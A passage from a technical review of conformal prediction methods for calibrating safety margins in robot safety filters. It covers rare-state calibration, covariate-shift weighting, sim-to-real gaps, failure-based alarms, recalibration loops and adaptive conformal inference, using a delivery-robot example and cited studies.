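Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, analyses the version that fits the coefficients only once. Its guarantee applies, with high probability, to the calibration set actually drawn. In a region that contains n_G calibration examples on average, miscoverage exceeds α by at most a constant times

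√(α·D/n_G) + D/n_G, where D = d·ln n + t

and t grows with the required confidence. With three functions, 10,000 independent steps and 200 near ones, this is 22 percentage points even if the constant is 1 and t is 0. The formula shows how the error grows as a region gets rarer, but it does not certify a useful bound for the delivery robot.

A single fit also tends to give too little coverage in small regions. Suppose the functions are separate indicators for the three regions. With 30 near examples, the fit chooses the 29th smallest score, which covers 93.5% of new errors on average, whereas the usual rule would choose the 30th. With five near examples, the fit chooses the largest score, which covers 83% on average. The usual rule would return an infinite bound, which shows that five examples are too few. The fit's bound is finite, so the engineer has to count the near examples separately.

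Gibbs, Cherian and Candès remove this bias by adding each new state to the calibration data with a hypothetical score t, refitting the coefficients, and checking whether t is within the fitted bound. The largest t that passes is the bound for that state. The exact coverage in each chosen region, mentioned earlier, requires a randomized version of this method and holds on average over calibration sets.

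Duchi compared the single fit with the refitted version on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using 10,000 calibration images, ten random functions and a 90% target. Both versions had coverage close to 90% in slices of 20% of the test images, while coverage with a single threshold varied more. Overall coverage was slightly below the target with the single fit and slightly above it with the refitted version. The single fit was about 8,000 times faster.

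### Choosing a method for a filter

The data needs in the table are for a 95% bound.

| Method | Guarantee | Data needed | Cost at each step | Smoothness of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled scores | Marginal | 19 calibration examples, plus enough rare states to train the spread model | One extra prediction | As smooth as the spread model |
| Conformalized quantile regression | Marginal | The same, but for a quantile model | One or two extra predictions | As smooth as the quantile model |
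| Localized, adjusted level | Marginal; state by state only in the limit, for smooth distributions | Enough examples close to every state visited | About n·log n operations, with the kernel values stored | Jumps from one observed score to another |
| Localized, randomized | Marginal, and approximate in any set with few visits near its border | About 19 examples within the bandwidth | A weighted quantile of n scores | Jumps, and changes at random |
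| Function class, one fit | Approximate under every reweighting in the class | Many examples wherever a function is meant to protect | A sum of d terms | As smooth as the functions |
| Function class, refitted | Exact in the chosen regions if randomized | At least 19 examples per region for a finite bound without randomization | An optimisation with about n + d variables | Mostly follows the functions, with random changes in the exact version |

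Guan, Hore and Barber, and Duchi tested their methods on simulated data, tables and images, so it is less certain how the methods behave inside a robot's control loop. In a comparison on 12 datasets, Braun and colleagues found that better coverage in difficult states often came with larger prediction sets.

The engineer can combine these methods, because the choice of score is separate from the choice of calibration method. For the delivery robot, a sensible start is a scaled score with a separate quantile for near states and a buffer at the border. This needs only one extra prediction per step, and the near region keeps its 95% coverage even if the spread model is poor. If the margin must be smooth everywhere, a single fit with a constant and exp(−h/h₀) is a good alternative, provided the engineer checks its near-state miss rate on fresh runs.

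## Getting enough calibration data from rare states

All of these methods need calibration examples from the dangerous states. A 1% bound for a region needs at least 99 visits to it (the 1/α − 1 minimum). If 2% of runs visit the region, collecting 99 visits takes 4,950 ordinary runs on average, or 825 hours of driving if a run lasts ten minutes. A 95% chance of getting the 99 visits requires about 5,800 runs.

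| Permitted miscoverage | Average number of runs for a finite bound | Average number of runs to reach the target with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 4,950 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 49,950 | 149,750 |

There are several ways to manage with fewer runs, but they all add an assumption or change what the guarantee covers.

### Sending the robot there on purpose

The simplest way to collect enough calibration data is to drive the robot into the region deliberately. Region coverage does not depend on how often the robot visits the region, so in principle 99 staged visits can replace 4,950 ordinary runs.

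But the staged visits must contain the same mix of states as ordinary ones. Suppose half of the delivery robot's ordinary visits to the near region are slow passes along a shelf, and the other half are fast approaches to a corner. Each visit contributes one error, with a standard deviation of 5 cm in slow visits and 15 cm in fast ones. The correct 95% bound for this mix is 24.7 cm. People who stage visits tend to drive carefully, so suppose 90% of the staged visits are slow. The bound computed from them is then 12.7 cm. In ordinary use, the error exceeds that bound in 20% of visits instead of 5%, and staging more visits with the same mix would not correct this.

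Staging too many fast visits is the safer mistake. If 90% of the staged visits were fast, the bound would be 28.7 cm, which is 4 cm too large, but it would fail in only 3% of ordinary visits. An engineer who is unsure of the mix should therefore stage more of the visits where the model is less accurate, or calibrate slow and fast visits separately.

The engineer can also match the ordinary mix of entry states by recording the position, heading and speed at which ordinary runs enter the region, then starting staged visits from those states. Repeats of the same entry resemble each other, so running each of 30 recorded entries three times does not give 90 independent visits.

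### Correcting the mix with weights

If the engineer knows how the mix differs, weights can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by how much more common its state is in use than in calibration:

w(x) = density of x in use / density of x in calibration.

The bound is then a weighted quantile of the scores, as in localized conformal prediction, but the weights come from this ratio instead of from closeness. The new state is again included in the total weight, with its score set to infinity. Average coverage in use is at least 1−α if the weights are correct and the errors in any given state have the same distribution in calibration and in use.

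Suppose the engineer has staged 90 slow visits and 10 fast ones, while ordinary use is half and half. Each slow visit gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each fast one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 278 = 36,

so the 100 visits are worth about 36. If the next visit is fast, its own share is 5/105, or 4.8%. That uses up nearly the whole 5% allowance, so the bound is the largest of the 100 scores. The same is true before a slow visit if the largest score comes from a fast one, as it nearly always will. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the ten fast visits, and about one such calibration in twenty would have coverage below 87%.

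Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. When they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, an unweighted bound covered 82.2% of cases and a weighted one covered 90.8%. Weighting also made coverage vary more between repetitions, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

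They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from the test data, that input's weight is p/(1−p). Coverage with these weights was 91.0%. This is useful for robots because estimating the weights requires only states, not errors. The engineer can log ordinary runs without an expensive reference instrument and use it only in staged visits. In about 2% of cases, one type of classifier gave a probability of exactly 1, which made the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

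Wrong weights reduce coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a result by Lei and Candès that the loss of average coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. Suppose the engineer believes that 30% of ordinary visits are fast when the true share is 50%. The result then limits the loss to 20 percentage points. The actual loss is much smaller, since with plenty of data the error bound would be 20.7 cm and miscoverage 8.3%. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of visit that is missing from the calibration set.

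Weighting over the whole state space also gives only marginal coverage. Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of cases in use, so its members get a weight of 21. Earlier analyses treated the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, but Pournaderi shows that the factor is only about 5 for a bound allowed to fail in 5% of cases. The factor is this small partly because the subgroup makes up less than 5% of cases in use, so the bound could fail on the whole subgroup and still meet its target. For a safety margin, the engineer should apply the weights within the near region.

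### Simulated visits

A simulator can produce thousands of near-boundary visits overnight, with the true distance known exactly and no damage from collisions. However, a guarantee calibrated on this data applies to the simulator and may not hold for the real system.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured how much this can reduce coverage. Their network estimates a satellite's position and orientation from an image. They calibrated it for 90% coverage on computer-generated images and tested it on photographs of a model satellite in a laboratory. Coverage fell to 80% in diffuse light and 66% under a direct lamp. In 8% of the diffuse-light photographs and 18% of the direct-lamp photographs, the method returned a plausible set of poses that did not include the true one, so nothing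 in the output showed that it was wrong. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports that, on the same collection of images, bounds from 1,000 synthetic images would have to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to cover 90% of the real cases.

Chenni and colleagues then used another network to make the synthetic calibration images look like the photographs. Coverage rose to between 92% and 94%, but the regions around the satellite's features became much larger, growing in two example images from a median radius of about 11 pixels to around 100. At a 95% target, the plain synthetic images instead gave higher coverage, about 97% compared with 94% to 95% for the altered ones, so a good result at one target level does not carry over to another. Chenni and colleagues stress that the method has no formal guarantee. Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance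 between the simulated and real error scores, and measuring that distance requires real examples with known errors. The simulated images don't need to look perfect as long as the network makes similar errors on them and on real images.

A simulator may also be least accurate near the boundary. *Physical AI* warns that a simulator fitted to one controller's behaviour can remain wrong in regions that the controller never visits.

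A few real visits can limit how much a bad simulator lowers coverage. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, take a quantile of the synthetic scores but keep it between two of the real ones. With 15 real scores, 1,000 synthetic ones and the settings from their experiments, the 95% bound is the larger of the synthetic quantile and the largest real score. Coverage is therefore at least 15/16, or about 94%, however poor the simulator is. With n real visits, a finite bound from this method can guarantee coverage of at most n/(n+1), so guaranteeing 99% still takes 99 real visits. But an engineer with only 15 gets a finite bound, and its coverage is close to the target if the simulator is good.

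Another approach, described in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), is to measure the difference between the robot and the simulator, add it to the simulated model as uncertainty, and then test the controller in many random runs. With confidence 1−(1−ε)^N, at least a share 1−ε of such runs will do no worse than the worst of N sampled runs. Covering 99% of runs with 95% confidence takes 299 simulated runs. The result applies to the real robot only if the added uncertainty is large enough in the dangerous states too.

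### Calibrating on failures

Some methods calibrate an alarm on examples of danger instead of calibrating a bound on the model's error. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, start with a model that predicts how safe the near future will be, for example the distance to the nearest car. They collect cases that turned out to be unsafe and set the alarm threshold so that it would have caught nearly all of them. By the usual ranking argument,

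P(alarm, given that danger follows) ≥ 1−ε.

For a 5% miss rate, the alarm needs more than 19 unsafe examples, and the recommended number is about 30. With fewer than the minimum, it has to sound all the time.

The miss rate was within one or two percentage points of the target on two collections of recorded city driving, one with 50 to 70 unsafe examples and the other with about 50. In the first collection, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe cases. For a robot gripper with simulated objects, the false alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. Removing safe examples to raise the share of unsafe ones did not change the driving results much, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples.

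This guarantee does not limit the model's error, so it gives the filter no margin to subtract from the barrier value. It holds even for a useless model. When Luo and colleagues replaced the gripper's safety prediction with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the alarm sounded in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) rely on a person's judgment instead of a predefined measure of safety. The person watches the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe, and the method records the state at that moment. The score of a new state is its squared distance to the nearest recorded unsafe state minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one. To set the threshold, they compute the same score for each recorded unsafe state, using only the other unsafe states and the safe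 ones. With 25 unsafe states and a 20% miss rate, the threshold is the 21st smallest of the 25 scores. They prove that the guarantee still holds when the data are reused this way, so no examples have to be held out.

This method was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had no information about where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of its flights. With an alarm based on 25 crashes, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision. A second test, with a quadrotor that steered through a gate by camera, used 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, and the average miss rate stayed below the limit.

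The experiments also varied which obstacles the quadrotor was likely to hit. With a 5% target, the miss rate stayed close to 5% as long as at least a quarter of the calibration flights started on each side of the room. When all the calibration flights started on one side, the miss rate rose sharply as flights from the other side became more common, which suggests that an alarm cannot be relied on to catch a kind of failure missing from its calibration data.

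*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to warn test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the alarm compares this prediction with those from 50 simulated flights that exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration. Over ten repetitions with 500 test flights, the miss rate stayed below its limit. All the flights were simulated, so the guarantee for a real aircraft depends on whether the simulations represent it well.

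These methods need few failures, but collecting them can still take many runs. If one run in a thousand fails, getting 30 failures takes about 30,000 runs. The methods therefore suit simulators, archives of past incidents and controllers that fail often.

### When there are still too few examples

Sometimes a weaker guarantee is enough. With 30 visits, the largest score covers a new visit with probability at least 30/31, or 96.8%, so the engineer can use a 95% bound but not a 99% one.

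If that is not acceptable, the bound is infinite and the robot is not allowed to enter the region. This matters little if the region is a corridor the robot seldom needs, but a great deal if it is the only doorway to the kitchen. Noise or a push may still carry the robot into the region, so the robot needs a rule for what to do there.

A fallback controller can provide that rule, for example by using a simple distance sensor instead of the network to stop the robot. It has to take over early enough, since the car in the first section needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, whatever controls the brakes. For the quadrotor with unknown obstacles, Feldman and colleagues used the alarm to switch to a controller that steers towards a recorded safe flight. Collisions fell from 52% to 14% of 50 flights, but some remained, so the fallback itself still needs testing.

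The switch should not depend only on the learned model's own prediction of danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice in 50 trials. For more than half of the actions that caused a spill, a model that used only camera images predicted less than a 20% chance of one, because the images did not show whether the bottle was full. Switching whenever the robot approaches a region with too few calibration examples avoids this problem.

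Merging the region with a neighbouring one gives a finite bound, but its coverage is guaranteed only on average over the merged region. If the delivery robot's engineer merges the near and middle regions, their joint 95% bound is 11.8 cm. It fails in 24% of near steps, compared with 64% for the fully pooled bound and a target of 5%. Near states make up a fifth of the merged region, so guaranteeing 95% coverage in near states requires calibrating the merged region at 99%. That takes 99 examples, about 20 of them from near states, so merging saves no data.

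## When the filter changes which states are visited

When an engineer calibrates a bound on runs of one controller and then builds it into the safety filter, the controller changes. The robot then visits other states, so its errors may have a different distribution from those in the calibration runs. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) notes that a bound calibrated on whole runs requires a frozen filter. If the engineer changes the filter using the new bound, they need to calibrate again or separately limit the shift in the error distribution.

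Suppose the delivery robot made its calibration runs with a fixed margin of 15 cm. The pooled 95% bound is only 4.7 cm, so the new filter lets the robot cut corners it used to avoid, and near states rise from 2% to 10% of its steps. If the extra time comes from far states, overall miscoverage becomes

0.82 × 2% + 0.08 × 24% + 0.10 × 64% ≈ 10%.

The bound now fails twice as often as it should. Misses in near states rise from about 460 an hour to about 2,300.

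As with the move to narrower corridors, separate regional bounds would keep their 95% coverage unless the new controller also changes the errors within a region. In the earlier example, where half of the near visits were slow and half fast, the correct near bound was 24.7 cm. If the new controller makes 90% of near visits fast, this bound fails in 9% of near visits instead of 5%. This loss of coverage matters, but it is much smaller than the pooled bound's loss in near states.

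### Planners favour optimistic errors

A planner that looks for safe actions also tends to pick those whose safety the model overestimates. Suppose a robot near an obstacle compares ten equally clear directions. The errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the planner takes the direction with the largest estimated clearance. The one-sided 95% bound of 16.4 cm fails for 5% of all directions, but for 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of the chosen ones. Although the average error over all directions is zero, the model overestimates the chosen direction's clearance by 15 cm on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The effect is weaker if the true clearances differ by much more than the errors, or if the errors in all directions are similar.

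Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, study a guarantee for this situation, called selection-conditional coverage:

P(error ≤ bound, given that the rule selected this case) ≥ 1−α.

They cite a drug-discovery dataset in which more than 30% of the promising-looking predictions were wrong, although the marginal miscoverage was set to 1%. Their method puts each calibration example in place of the selected case and keeps it only if the selection rule would have made the same selection. The remaining examples are exchangeable with the selected case, so their scores give a valid bound. The method requires the original data to be exchangeable and the rule not to depend on the order of the calibration examples.

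For a single decision, the idea fits the robot fairly well. The engineer can treat each logged decision as one example and score only the chosen direction, which raises the 95% bound from 16.4 to 25.7 cm. The same margin applies to all ten directions, so it doesn't change which one looks best. (A log of a motion model's errors contains only chosen actions anyway, because the robot never sees the outcome of the others.)

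Jin and Ren's method fits a whole run less well, because each choice affects which states the robot reaches next, and the method does not correct for states that the old controller never visited. The method also computes the bound after the selection, whereas a filter uses its bound to make the selection. If the filter rejects the chosen action and the planner proposes another, the new selection needs its own bound.

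### Recalibrating after each change

Density-ratio weights can correct for a known shift, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that these ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. It is more direct to run the robot with the new filter, recalibrate on those runs, and repeat.

Repeated recalibration may never settle. When near states make up 10% of the states visited, the delivery robot's pooled 95% bound is 7.5 cm. If this larger margin keeps the robot away from obstacles and near states fall back to 2%, the next calibration gives 4.7 cm again. The margin then alternates between the two values, with overall miscoverage of 10% at 4.7 cm and 1.4% at 7.5 cm.

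Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study this loop for vehicles that react to one another. They prove that the loop converges if changing the margin by 1 cm moves the next calibrated bound by less than 1 cm. For the delivery robot, changing the margin by 2.8 cm moves the bound by 2.8 cm, so the condition fails. They also smooth the updates by averaging the old margin with the new bound. If the delivery robot's near share changes linearly between the two margins, averaging with equal weights moves the margin from 4.7 to 6.1 cm and then to 5.9 cm, where it stays.

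In their simulations, the one-off calibration used 1,000 runs, and the iterative versions used 250 runs in each of four rounds. One iterative version also retrained the model that predicts the other vehicles' paths. Only one vehicle used a calibrated margin in the two-vehicle simulations, while all of them did in the three-vehicle simulations.

| Method | Two vehicles: misses (limit 15%) | Two vehicles: successful runs | Three vehicles: misses (limit 10%) | Three vehicles: successful runs |
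|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The one-off bound was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too small with three, so an engineer cannot assume the shift goes in the safe direction. With three vehicles, recalibration without retraining also stayed slightly above the limit. When Binny and Dixit ran it longer, the bounds started changing again, which suggests the apparent end point was unstable.

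Their guarantee applies only once the loop has converged. As *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes about iterative calibration, convergence does not imply coverage after each update. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, guarantee coverage in every round by adding an allowance for the coming change. Let r be the current margin, q the bound calibrated on runs with that margin, and r′ the next margin. If changing the margin by 1 cm can increase any run's error by at most κ cm, the next margin must satisfy

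r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

The smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r. The second case requires κ < 1. For example, with r = 30 cm, q = 10 cm and κ = 0.5, the next margin is 16.7 cm instead of 10 cm.

The method requires an initial margin already known to be safe and a correct value of κ, which combines how strongly the planner reacts to the margin with how strongly the surroundings react to the planner. If both requirements are met and the planner finds a solution, each new controller has the required coverage with high probability over the calibration runs. The proof that the margin converges requires κ < 1/3.

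In a simulation of a car meeting a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a 90% target, recalibrating without the allowance gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, while coverage with the allowance stayed on target. A second test, with quadcopters, used κ = 0.6, a value the convergence proof doesn't cover. The margin still shrank from 8 m to 3.8 m in the first update and to about 1 m by the fifth. None of the compared methods had a collision, so this test shows that the margin can shrink safely but not that the allowance was necessary. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance for controllers based on barrier values.

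Even after the margin converges, average coverage can hide poor coverage near the safety boundary. At the delivery robot's stable margin of 5.9 cm, overall coverage is 95%, but the error exceeds the bound in 56% of steps near the boundary. The engineer should therefore recalibrate a separate bound for each region in every round.

After the last change, the engineer can freeze the controller and test it on fresh runs, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* does. If k of N independent runs become unsafe, the lower confidence limit for the share of safe runs is a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. If none of 100 runs becomes unsafe, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 97% of future runs will be safe. This bound applies to the outcomes of whole runs and no longer holds if the controller changes again.

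### Adjusting the bound during a run

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), changes the bound after every step. It replaces the fixed α with a working level α_t and uses the (1−α_t) quantile of the past errors as the bound. Write m_t = 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ·(α − m_t),

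where λ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t and so enlarges the next bound, and a hit lets it shrink slightly.

Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + λ) / (λT).

This result requires no assumption about the data, so it holds however the filter changes the robot's path. If α_t falls to zero or below, the bound is infinite, no miss can occur, and α_t rises again. If α_t reaches 1, every step counts as a miss and α_t falls. α_t therefore stays in a limited range, which is possible only if the number of misses stays close to the number permitted. With α = 5% and λ = 0.05, the miss rate over the first 1,000 steps is within 2 percentage points of 5%.

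The robot has to learn its model's true error after each step. With a motion model, it can compare the predicted next state with the measured one. To measure the error of its distance network, the delivery robot would need an accurate onboard reference sensor, which would make the network largely unnecessary.

The guarantee is also an average over time. It permits about 50 misses in 1,000 steps, and these can include all 20 near steps.

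Long periods in far states make this worse. Suppose the delivery robot takes its quantiles from a long log with the original mixture of states. During a long drive through far states, the bound shrinks towards 3.9 cm, which covers 95% of errors in the far region but is too small in 70% of near steps. With λ = 0.005, a visit of 20 near steps then has about 13 misses and enlarges the bound only to about 5.8 cm. About 500 far steps bring it back to about 4 cm before the next visit. With λ = 0.05, two misses in a row make the bound infinite for four steps. It then falls to about 18 cm and, after one more step without a miss, to about 13 cm.

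This instability comes partly from the guarantee itself. Over 1,000 independent steps, an ideal 95% bound misses 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. To keep the count closer to 50, a method must shrink the bound after a lucky stretch and enlarge it after an unlucky one, although neither stretch gives any information about the model. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data if the permitted deviation of the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T. If it must shrink faster, as with a fixed λ, coverage at individual steps has to get worse.

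Other variants make the bound respond better over time, but not across states. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits on coverage over shorter periods. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) instead gives recent errors more weight when calibrating a quadrotor's motion model in flight. If each step reduces the weight of old errors by 1%, an error from 500 steps ago has less than 1% of the newest error's weight, so the last approach to an obstacle eventually has little effect on this bound too.

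In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) change the update so that a miss that leaves the robot in an unsafe state counts as more than one miss, in proportion to how serious the violation is. On the Mountain Car problem with α = 10%, the robot was in an unsafe state in 1.5% of steps, compared with 6.0% under the ordinary update, and task performance was slightly worse. The extra weight takes effect only after a violation. An engineer could apply it earlier by counting every miss in a near state ten times. In the long run, at most five steps in every 1,000 could then be misses in near states, which is a quarter of the delivery robot's near steps.

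### Two adaptive safety filters

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies the update to a filter called ACoFi. A neural network estimates how safe the proposed action is. The error score is how much this estimate exceeds a second one, computed after the next observation. If the first estimate minus the current bound is too low, a learned fallback controller takes over.

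In a simulated driving course, each run lasted 1,000 steps. Without a filter, the learned safety value was negative in an average of 287 steps per run, and the car reached an average of 5.9 goals. These averages fell to 140 steps and 1.2 goals with a fixed threshold, and to 20 steps and 0.8 goals with ACoFi at α = 10%. But the guarantee concerns the learned safety value, which may be wrong.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this can fail. Their simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. (A world model is a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change.) ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle. The two safety estimates that ACoFi compares were both learned from the same world model, so they could agree even when that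 model was wrong.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the predicted list of numbers and the one computed from the next image. Their filter uses the lowest safety value within a radius of the prediction. Adaptive conformal inference sets this radius, which cannot exceed a fixed cap. To choose the cap, they find the error that at most a share α_run of the steps exceed in each calibration run, then take the usual quantile of these errors over runs.

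The cap prevents an infinite radius, which could leave the robot with no permitted action, but it also leaves errors larger than the cap uncovered. With high probability over runs, the share of misses is at most α + α_run plus a term that shrinks as the run length T grows. In a simulated robot-arm task with α = 20% and α_run = 10%, the limit is 30% plus 17/T, or 47% for a run of 100 steps.

The filter did better in tests than this limit suggests. On a real robot arm, they replayed recorded runs that had ended in failure, adding a delay to the camera images. Their filter prevented about twice as many of these failures as the best alternative. They acknowledge that the theorem requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and that the filter's own recovery actions can violate this requirement.

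### Updating each region separately

An engineer can keep a separate working level for each region and update it only while the robot is in that region. Steps in the far region then no longer shrink the bound in the near region, and the guarantee applies within each region, with T replaced by T_k, the number of steps in region k. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a related method that uses group-specific parameters and also requires the engineer to choose a learning rate.

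The regions must not depend on the bound. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves its results on coverage by group only for groups that do not depend on the prediction. "Estimated barrier value below 25 cm" is therefore a suitable region, but "steps where the filter intervened" is not, because the bound affects when the filter intervenes.

Separate updates help, but their guarantee takes a long time to become useful near the boundary. The delivery robot has only 20 near steps in every 1,000. With λ = 0.05, the guarantee for the near region after 1,000 steps allows a deviation of 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the deviation to 2 points takes 1,000 near steps, or about 1.4 hours of driving. A single miss can also raise the near bound from 19.6 to about 30 cm. With λ = 0.005, a miss would raise the bound only to about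 20 cm, but reaching the 2-point guarantee would take 13 hours.

A safer filter therefore uses the larger of a calibrated regional bound and the adaptive bound. The update counts only the adaptive bound's misses, so that bound's long-run limit on misses still applies. In near states, the margin never falls below 19.6 cm, however long the robot has driven without a miss. The margin can still grow if the network gets worse, and if it becomes infinite, the fallback controller has to take over.
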